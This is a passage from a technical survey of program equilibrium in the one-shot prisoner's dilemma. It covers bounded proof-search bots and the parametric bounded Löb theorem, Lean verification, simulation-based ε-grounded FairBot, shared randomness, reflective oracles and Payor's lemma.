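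Barasz and colleagues also asked whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet". They considered the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the setup, followed by the enormous computations that even the finite versions might need. They thought governments and corporations were more like the agents in their theorems than individual people are, but they didn't think it would be straightforward to apply the results to such organisations.

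## Theorems when proof search is limited

A version of FairBot that could enter a real contest has to give up its search at some point. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", gives up at a fixed proof length:

> Search every proof of up to k characters for a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The number k is the proof budget, and each value of k gives a different program. DupocBot always halts because there are only finitely many texts of k characters or fewer. It is also unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

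The limit on proof length matters even in the simplest matches. Critch and colleagues show this with CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects if it finds a proof of up to k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. When k is 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no formal proof that DefectBot defects is that short. When k is a billion, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

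### Does DupocBot cooperate with itself?

Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that two FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't limit the proof's length. When proofs are limited to k characters, the infinite regress again seems to be a serious problem. Proving that DupocBot cooperates with its copy seems to require proving that the copy proves that the first one proves, and so on, which would not fit in k characters. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

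In fact they cooperate, provided that k is large enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in revised form in 2019, derives this from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be any statement about a number k. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

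> If the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold such that it proves p(k) for all k above the threshold.

Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The proof system can prove this implication from DupocBot's code for all values of k at once. The theorem then implies that DupocBot cooperates with its copy at every budget above the threshold.

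### Why the proof fits

The regress doesn't exhaust the budget because applying a general proof to a particular number adds very little length. Suppose a proof of N characters establishes some statement for every k. Adding a line that substitutes one trillion for k gives a proof for that case. One trillion has 40 binary digits, while the budget is a trillion characters. The length of the extra line grows like the logarithm of k, so a large enough budget always has room for it.

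This argument needs a proof system with four properties:

- It can express any computable function, as Peano Arithmetic can.
- It writes the number k in roughly log k symbols. Textbook Peano Arithmetic writes 5 as "the successor of the successor of…" and would need about k symbols, which is the entire budget.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof doesn't have to repeat a long expression.
- It can check its own proofs at a reasonable cost. If φ has a proof of k characters, the system must be able to prove that fact in some larger number of characters, E(k).

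The fourth property is the bounded counterpart of the rule that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. Critch's original theorem allows E to be any computable function, as long as the budget grows fast enough relative to E. He argues that E(k) should be proportional to k in a well-designed system, and he, Dennis and Russell assume that it is in their 2022 paper.

The proof follows that of the ordinary theorem but also keeps track of proof lengths. It uses an intermediate length limit g(k), chosen to grow faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below k.

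1. The diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". A single proof establishes the equivalence for all k.
2. Now reason inside the system, and suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. This supposition then has a proof of its own, of at most E(g(k)) characters.
3. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k once k is large.
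4. By the theorem's hypothesis, p(k) follows. So for all large k, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k).
5. Line 4 is equivalent to ψ(k). Lines 1 to 4 therefore prove ψ(k) for all large k at once, in some fixed number of characters N.
6. Applying that proof to a particular k adds about log k characters, and for large k the total is less than g(k). So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows by line 4.

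The phrase "for large k" recurs, and each time it means k above a constant that depends on the details of the proof system. The theorem shows that this threshold exists but does not give its value.

### Different budgets

Two programmers who have never spoken are unlikely to choose the same k. Suppose Row's program has budget m and Column's has budget n. Any proof about Column's program has to refer to that program, so it has to include n. If the digits of n alone would fill m characters, Row's program can't prove anything about Column's.

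Critch's 2016 paper addresses this by letting the search limit rise with the length of the opponent's code. A program with budget m searches proofs of up to m + G characters, where G is an allowance that depends on that length. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof within this limit that the opponent will cooperate. He proves that for any two G-fair designs there is a threshold such that they cooperate with each other whenever both budgets exceed it, even if the budgets differ. If the time needed to check a proof is proportional to its length, the allowance only needs to grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code.

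The proof applies the bounded theorem to a broader statement p(k): "for all budgets m and n above k, the two programs cooperate". Applying a proof of p(k) to any such pair of budgets adds only the characters needed to write m and n.

The two programs don't have to share code or even a programming language, so this result keeps the robustness of the unlimited version. But each program must be able to verify the other's cooperation within its budget. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot will defect if its opponent's code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. They count this as an advantage, since it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can check.

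The 2016 paper also explains why Row's program could not get 5 by finding its proof and then printing "defect". Suppose the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, so that nothing Row's program prints can change what Column's program prints. Column's program would still have defected, because it would have found no proof that a program written this way cooperates.

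### Programs that prove conditionals

DupocBot requires a proof that its opponent will cooperate, full stop. Critch and colleagues also define a program with a weaker requirement, CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation":

> Search every proof of up to k characters for a proof that if this program cooperates, then the opponent cooperates. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

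Critch and colleagues prove that with large enough budgets, two CIMCICs cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, and that CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. Given a proof that both programs cooperate, a few more lines prove the conditional CIMCIC searches for. If the first proof takes up at most half the budget, the extra lines fit in the other half. Mutual cooperation is therefore self-fulfilling in the way the bounded theorem requires. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because if it cooperates and the conditional is true, its opponent cooperates too.

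In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove CIMCIC's conditional. This causes no trouble in a sound system, meaning one that proves only true statements. CIMCIC would respond to such a proof by cooperating, which would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system contains no such proof.

The same convention causes another of their programs to fail. DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection", is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it finds a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. In an exercise, Critch and colleagues say that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate when they meet, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that this is wrong. A proof that DIMCID defects also proves the conditional, because it makes the "if" part false. DIMCID would therefore defect if it found such a proof, and by the bounded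 theorem it follows that DIMCID does defect for large k. The argument does not depend on the opponent, so DIMCID defects against everybody, as DefectBot does, but takes longer to do so.

This also implies that DIMCID and DupocBot defect against each other, which resolves a case Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. A designer who wants something like DIMCID could use DIMDID, which searches for a proof that if it defects, its opponent defects. DIMDID does cooperate with CooperateBot.

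### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot never exploits anyone, since it defects only after proving that its opponent defects. It looks kinder than DupocBot, but two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. The bounded theorem applies to them with "defects" in place of "cooperates", just as Löb's theorem applied to RaifBot, which is CupodBot with unlimited search. (Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to become transparent to each other should therefore first become more like DupocBot.)

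When proof search is unlimited, FairBot exploits RaifBot because Peano Arithmetic can never prove that such a search will fail. This explanation doesn't apply to DupocBot and CupodBot, whose searches are bounded. When a bounded search fails, the system can in principle prove this by checking every candidate.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they play against each other, but couldn't prove it. They saw a natural argument from symmetry, in which each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so the two should make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. This isn't a proof, because the symmetry may not hold for the proof checker. If the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a proof about cooperation and the matching proof about defection might have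 different lengths, and one might fit in the budget while the other doesn't.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They take Peano Arithmetic and add one symbol for each action. A new axiom states that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. If someone exchanges the two action symbols throughout a valid proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length. (The names of programs need care, because a plain number would stay the same when the symbols change places. The authors build names that turn into the name of the mirror-image program.)

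The outcome then takes five steps:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot.
2. With the labels exchanged, that statement becomes "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove.
3. The budgets are equal, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected. DupocBot is unexploitable, so this can't happen.
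5. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. Unlike the results from the bounded Löb's theorem, this one holds at every budget, not only above a threshold. It depends on the choice of proof system, so the question remains open for systems that assign fixed numbers to the two actions.

For large budgets, the results so far give these payoffs, with the row program's first:

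| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| DefectBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| CupodBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | undecided |
| CIMCIC | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | undecided | 3, 3 |

### Why some matches stay undecided

In the undecided matches, one program has to prove that another program's search failed. Duclaux and colleagues give a simple example with CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is, letter for letter, CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates with DupocBot at every budget.

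DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. It is easy to prove that DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs, but DupocBot must prove that CupodTrollBot found no proof that they are the same. An inconsistent proof system would contain such a proof, so DupocBot has to show, within k characters, that the system yields no contradiction in proofs of up to roughly k characters.

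Such a proof doesn't always fit within the budget, as another of their programs shows. When AntiBot plays a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and would have proved something false, so the search must fail and AntiBot defects. No proof of at most k characters shows that AntiBot defects, since the search would have found it. Proving what a program does after a failed search can therefore take more characters than the search allowed.

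In a match like DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, whether the proof fits within the search limit depends on a question in mathematical logic. For any number n, the proof system can prove that none of its proofs of n symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction, since there are finitely many to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof must be at least as long as some small power of n. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot's search succeeded, about n symbols would be enough, so any proof that DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot would also settle the question.

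Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of them and proved that the other nine depend on questions of this kind. In one of the nine, CupodBot against CIMCIC, Critch and colleagues had ruled out only one of the four possible outcomes, and the other three are still possible.

The problem also affects PrudentBot, because checking that a proof-searching opponent defects against DefectBot means proving that a search failed. The unlimited PrudentBot makes this check in a stronger system. Duclaux and colleagues observe that with budgets there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". Their bounded PrudentBot uses the same k for both of its checks, and nobody knows whether it cooperates with DupocBot or even with a copy of itself. The natural counterpart of the stronger system would be a larger budget for the DefectBot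 check than for the cooperation check.

The same difficulty arises in games with more than two actions. Critch and colleagues add a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. They ask for a program that aims first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches only if neither is achievable. The program's second search matters only if the first fails, so its opponent has to reason about that failure. Löbian cooperation avoids this because it depends only on searches that succeed.

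### Which programs survive

Critch and colleagues also asked when a population that contains DupocBots will evolve into one where every member rewards legible cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a special case using their table of outcomes. The population mixed eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot and TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent would do against CooperateBot. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. A program's share of the population grew whenever it earned more than the average.

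All 1,000 random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, and in 955 CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived too. These runs assumed that the proof doesn't fit in the budget in undecided matches. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end of the simulation.

This is encouraging for DupocBot, but the simulation doesn't penalize proof search. Critch and colleagues had suggested subtracting such a penalty from the payoffs. In a fully cooperative population, CooperateBot earns as much as DupocBot without searching for proofs, so even a small penalty would presumably let CooperateBot displace DupocBot. DefectBot could then exploit CooperateBot.

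### Checking the theory by machine

The mistake about DIMCID appeared in a paper by three experienced researchers, in an exercise they considered easy. Duclaux and colleagues cite the risk of such errors as a reason to have a computer check every result. They wrote the theory in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program, the kernel, verifies each step.

The result is about 159,000 lines long and contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The authors designed the definitions and statements, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the rest over about two months. The kernel checks every proof, no matter who or what wrote it, so a reader who wants to trust the results only has to examine ten basic definitions.

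About 96,000 of those lines prove the fourth property, that the system can check its own proofs with a reasonable amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is sufficient. So the bounded theorem no longer depends on an unproved assumption about efficiency, at least for their system.

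A. M. Berns had already written a Lean version of the modal agents from the unlimited theory, but it doesn't include proof lengths, so it can't be used to study proof budgets. The abstract of *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) describes a Lean library of nine programs with limited proof search and a language-model pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a checked theorem about how it plays. People had proved the outcomes of all 45 pairings by hand, and the pipeline re-proved 40 of them without help.

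In a sense the pipeline does what DupocBot does, since it finds proofs about how two programs will play against each other. But it runs outside the match, and its proofs are in Lean, not in the formal system in which the programs search for proofs.

### Could anyone run DupocBot?

The proof search that Critch and colleagues wrote in Python goes through every possible text in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a proof. Python counts 100 characters as printable, so there are 10⁴⁰ texts of 20 characters. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe to check them all. It still wouldn't find a proof that the opponent cooperates, because a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement takes 24 characters in their notation.

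A practical program would not search in this way, and Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If the proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself comes first on the list, both programs cooperate within a fraction of a second. More realistically, a program could use the heuristics of existing proof assistants, software that helps people find and check formal proofs. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots built this way could run on an ordinary retail computer and cooperate, and they invite someone to try it.

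They acknowledge that the more the shortcut speeds up the search, the less the two programs can differ. A stored proof covers only the opponents that its author had in mind. In the extreme case, programmers would again have to agree on details beforehand, as they do with CliqueBot. The proposed experiment would therefore also measure how much the two programs can differ before they stop cooperating.

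Nobody seems to have published a DupocBot that runs its own proof search. Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as finite but "computationally impractical", and they establish every outcome by proof, without running the programs. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), complains more generally that attempts to make program equilibrium concrete either assume that agents read each other's code or remain "pen-and-paper".

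There is no good estimate of the necessary budget either. The polynomial bound offers little guidance because the sixteenth power of log₂ k doesn't drop below k until k reaches about 3.5 × 10³². Even if all the constants are ignored, a proof that relies on this bound establishes cooperation only at budgets that no computer could store. The true threshold may be far lower, especially if the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length, as Critch expected.

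In September 2026, Levine listed the size of the search budget needed for cooperation as an open problem for mathematicians. He writes that an explicit formula would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, he suggests writing two specific programs, giving them a proof system much weaker than Peano Arithmetic, and increasing the search budget until they cooperate.

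## Theorems on programs that simulate each other, and other probabilistic versions

Two programs that each run the other before moving never finish. Proof search avoids this, but nobody knows how large a proof budget it needs. Oesterheld went back to simulation and added one line of code. The result is the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability such as 0.1:

```
epsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent):
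    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(epsilonGroundedFairBot)
```

When Row's program plays a copy of itself, it cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates Column's program. The simulated program follows the same rule, so the chain reaches n simulations with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. That probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability one. The average number of simulations is (1−ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1.

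The last copy in the chain cooperates, and each earlier copy makes the same move, back to Row's program. Row's program therefore cooperates every time, not just with high probability. Column's program runs a separate chain with its own random numbers and reaches the same result. If the first instruction were "defect" instead, both programs would always defect, so the programmer has to pick the good outcome, as with proof search.

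The program never examines the opponent's text, so stray spaces and reordered clauses make no difference. It also works on programs that are too complicated to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives large neural networks as an example.

### How large ε can be

The ε-grounded FairBot is strictly speaking exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If ε is too large, an opponent gets a higher expected payoff by defecting against it than by cooperating.

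Suppose Column submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Row submits another program, which cooperates against it with probability q. Column's program runs its simulation of Row's program on the same input that the real one receives, so the simulation also cooperates with probability q. Column's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)q.

If Row submits DefectBot, q is 0 and Row's average payoff is 5ε + 1(1−ε) = 1 + 4ε. This is no more than the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 as long as ε is at most 1/2.

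A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Let d = 1 − q be the probability that Row's program defects. Column's program then defects with probability (1−ε)d. The two programs draw their random numbers independently, so Row's average payoff is

3(1−d)(1−(1−ε)d) + 5d(1−(1−ε)d) + 1·d(1−ε)d = 3 + (3ε−1)d − (1−ε)d².

When d is small, the last term is negligible, and Row gains from defecting if 3ε − 1 is positive. Row therefore can't gain from any deviation if ε is at most 1/3, but can if ε is larger. Row gains 2 points each time its program defects against a cooperator. It loses 3 points each time Column's program copies a defection, but this happens only 1−ε times as often. If Row's program defects all the time, Row gains less per defection, because the two programs then often defect together, which gives Row only 1 point.

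With ε = 0.4, for example, DefectBot gets 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six averages about 3.02. The upper limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, which allows ε to be as large as 2/3.

### A repeated game in the program's head

The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The ε instruction corresponds to the first round, when there is nothing to copy yet, and each simulation corresponds to looking back at the previous round.

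Oesterheld generalised this to other two-player games. Any repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move can become a program for the one-round game, and he proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including how much an opponent can gain at its expense. Tit for tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round, and the ε-grounded FairBot likewise loses to DefectBot only when the ε instruction applies.

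Like tit for tat, it also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues had considered this a serious fault in FairBot, but Oesterheld told Filan that whether it is one depends on who wrote the opponent. An author could draw a program at random from a list. The first program on the list is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the first, the third only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. A player who defects against CooperateBot gains if the author drew the first program, but if the author drew the second, it defects against that player. Someone who knows the literature might submit a program chosen this way. In a tournament full of people who had thought about the problem for ten minutes, Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots.

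Many good repeated-game strategies depend on more than the opponent's last move. "Grim trigger" defects forever after the opponent defects once, so it depends on the whole history. "Win-stay, lose-switch" repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it depends on both players' last moves. A program that followed either rule would have to start several simulations, and each of those would start several more.

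### More than two players

The same problem arises with a third player. If each program simulates both of its opponents with probability 1−ε, it starts 2(1−ε) simulations on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so simulations multiply faster than they end. An appendix to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that the probability that the programs finish is then at most ε/(1−ε), so with ε = 0.1, at least eight matches in nine would run forever.

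In some games, each program needs to simulate only one opponent. The appendix gives a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of its two opponents, chosen at random, and copies its move. If one player deviates by defecting with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1−ε)/(1+ε). The deviator then loses at least as much as it gains if ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

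Other games require a targeted punishment. In one example, two players can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. The third player is in effect a referee and can only transfer 3 points between the other two. Suppose the referee's program simulates the first player and finds that it defects. The first player may have defected unprovoked, or its program may have simulated the second player, found a defection and retaliated. With only one simulation, the referee can't tell which of them to punish.

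Cooper and colleagues solved this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. In their construction, each program works as follows:

1. It receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts the entries before the first one below ε. If there are T of them, it treats the match as round T+1 of a repeated game.
2. If T is 0, it makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, once for each earlier round. It puts them in those rounds by removing entries from the front of the list.
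4. It applies a repeated-game strategy to the moves it has seen.

With ε = 0.1 and a list that begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the program is in round 3. It simulates the others on the list starting at 0.04 to get their opening moves, and on the list starting at 0.35 to get their moves in round 2. Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that started it, so nothing runs forever, however many opponents there are. The strategy can also use the full history, which makes grim trigger possible and lets the referee see who defected first.

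The results then depend on whether the players share one list. With a shared list, every program reconstructs the same history, and the match is like one round of a repeated game that all of them have followed. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case, showing that simulation can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point. The feasible payoffs include some that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out, because the players can use the shared numbers to coordinate their moves.

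This requires more agreement than the two-player program did. The programs match a repeated game exactly only if they all use the same list and the same ε. If the values of ε differ, the programs still finish, but the theorem no longer describes what they do. The programs also have to punish any program that uses private random numbers, since the others can't reproduce its choices. Filan objected that this rule seems hard to coordinate on, because people might consider their private random numbers their own business. Oesterheld agreed that the point was reasonable. Some uses of private randomness are harmless, such as choosing a password, and a designer would have to decide what to allow in each game.

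### Why punishments fail to line up

Without a shared list, each program can run the same procedure on its own private numbers. It then reconstructs a history that the other players' programs haven't seen. Cooper and colleagues show what goes wrong with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- A lone defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing. If several pirates defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each.
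- If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.
- A lone lawyer can't stop a defector. If nobody defects, the pirate who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting unless both of the others hire lawyers. With shared random numbers, both can do so because their programs detect the same defection. Pirate 1 would then do worse by defecting, getting 9 instead of 10.

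Now suppose that the numbers are private. Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, basing its decision on the number just after the first entry below ε. When Pirate 2's program simulates earlier rounds, it removes entries from the front of its list but never reaches that number. The simulated Pirate 1 therefore defects in every round of Pirate 2's history or in none, so simulating more rounds doesn't make detection more likely. Pirates 2 and 3 each independently detect the plan with probability at most 3/4.

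If each hires a lawyer on seeing a defection, they both do so in only 9/16 of matches:

| Pirate 1's move | Both others hire lawyers (9/16) | At most one does (7/16) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect (3/4 of the time) | 9 | 14 | 11.19 |
| Cooperate (1/4 of the time) | 9 | 10 | 9.44 |

Pirate 1 averages 10.75, which is more than 10. If the others respond by defecting instead, Pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Pirate 1 also profits because what happens in a simulation is independent of what happens in the match, so Pirates 2 and 3 sometimes hire lawyers when Pirate 1 has cooperated.

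Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers. In effect, any such program runs in a random round and can detect only deviations in earlier rounds. Let t be the latest round that Pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that Pirate 1 cooperates before round t and defects from that round on. To deter this, Pirate 2's program must reach round t+1 with probability at least 3/4. But Pirate 2 could then cooperate before round t+1 and defect from that round on. To deter that, Pirate 1's program must reach round t+2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

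The trouble arises from punishments that work only in combination. If each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do, the punishments needn't coincide, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared numbers. In the game with the referee, which is of this kind, a defector gains 5 but loses 3 if the referee punishes and another 3 if the other player does. With private numbers, each of the two detects a defection with probability at least 1−ε, so the defector's expected loss is at least 6(1−ε). This exceeds 5 if ε is below 1/6, which makes full cooperation an equilibrium.

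Programs can sometimes do better if only one of them simulates. Suppose Row has $3 and can keep it or send it to Column. If Row sends the money, it doubles to $6, and Column can keep it all or return $4. Column submits a program that always returns the $4. Row's program simulates it twice, with different random numbers, and sends the $3 only if Column's program returns the $4 both times. If Column switches to a program that keeps all the money with probability d, Column averages (1−d)²(2 + 4d) dollars, which is never more than the $2 it gets by always returning the $4. With only one simulation, the average would be (1−d)(2 + 4d) dollars, and Column could raise it to $2.25 by keeping all the money a quarter of the time.

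No one has determined exactly which outcomes programs can sustain by simulating each other without shared numbers. No one has proved a full folk theorem for proof-searching programs with shared numbers either, though Oesterheld told Filan he was "pretty sure" that one holds.

### Do the different types cooperate with each other?

Robust cooperation is more useful if it also works between programs that use different methods, so Oesterheld's 2022 note compares five programs: CliqueBot, DupocBot, CIMCIC (which looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates), PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot. CliqueBot defects against the other four, and they defect against it. Those four all cooperate with one another if PrudentBot is slightly modified.

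The match between DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot uses Löb's theorem again:

1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying.
3. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. All of this follows from the two programs' code, so it is itself provable.
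4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. DupocBot finds it and both cooperate.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because the statement it tries to prove is line 2 with its own name in place of DupocBot's.

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxed the test to require defection against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1−ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 1 + 4ε on average, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 1−ε. A PrudentBot written with θ = 0.95 would therefore cooperate with a FairBot written with ε = 0.01 but not with one written with ε = 0.1.

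These proofs are about idealised programs. The note ignores limits on proof length, which it says matter little for its purposes but more for PrudentBot, whose bounded version remains an open case even against its own copy. The result is still encouraging, because two people who have never spoken can choose different code and different methods, and their programs will still cooperate.

### Replacing simulation with an oracle

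A program that copies its opponent needs only the probability that the opponent will cooperate. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, study an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions about such probabilities, even for programs that consult it themselves. A program can ask the oracle whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

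The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle can't always answer "yes" or always answer "no", because the program would make either answer wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is the borderline case where random answers are allowed.

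Fallenstein and colleagues prove that oracles of this kind exist, and use them to define agents that maximise their expected payoff while treating other agents as an ordinary part of the environment. These agents recover classical game theory, including its Nash equilibria, so they defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Access to an oracle therefore doesn't lead to cooperation by itself, and someone still has to write a program that reciprocates.

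Suppose each of two such programs cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability is then consistent, so the outcome depends on which one the oracle supplies. Under the ε rule, each program instead cooperates with probability ε plus (1−ε) times the other's probability, and the only solution is that both cooperate for certain.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a program called NicerBot, whose probability of cooperating is ε higher than its opponent's, and notes that it isn't a best response to itself. An opponent that defects with probability ε still faces certain cooperation from NicerBot, so it averages 3 + 2ε rather than 3. The ε-grounded rule doesn't allow this, because any drop in the opponent's cooperation lowers its own.

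No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, without ever indicating how close it is. The paper says limit-computability makes a real-world counterpart "at least distantly plausible", but that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle. If the players consult different reflective oracles, their predictions may not agree.

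### Payor's lemma and cooperation without certainty

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains that when MIRI's research shifted from proofs towards reflective oracles and other probabilistic methods, it lost the cooperation that had come from Löb's theorem. Real agents can rarely prove anything about each other, so a version of Löbian cooperation that works with strong beliefs would apply much more widely.

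Löb's theorem no longer holds after this change. Suppose an agent believes a statement when it assigns that statement a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. The proof of Löb's theorem requires that an agent that believes both "if A, then B" and A also believes B. But probabilities above 0.9 for the first two guarantee only a probability above 0.8 for B, and further uses of the rule weaken the conclusion again.

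*comparing payor and loeb* gives a more intuitive reason. If "prove" were replaced with "believe", Löb's theorem would imply that anyone who trusts their own belief about a statement must believe the statement. But a person can be confident that their forecast is reliable while giving rain tomorrow a 5% chance. The post adds that Löbian cooperation can be fragile even with proofs, because it may depend on whether a program reasons in Peano Arithmetic or a slightly stronger system. Intuitively, an agent that is almost sure both systems are sound shouldn't care which it uses.

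James Payor's lemma offers a possible replacement. With □x again meaning "x is provable", it states that if a formal system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Andrew Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* applies it to groups. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x, which says that if the group's cooperation is provable, then the group cooperates. If that statement is provable, every member cooperates, so x is true. This is exactly what the lemma needs:

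1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x says.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, from the members' code.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch's post puts the equivalent argument via Löb's theorem at about 18 lines.

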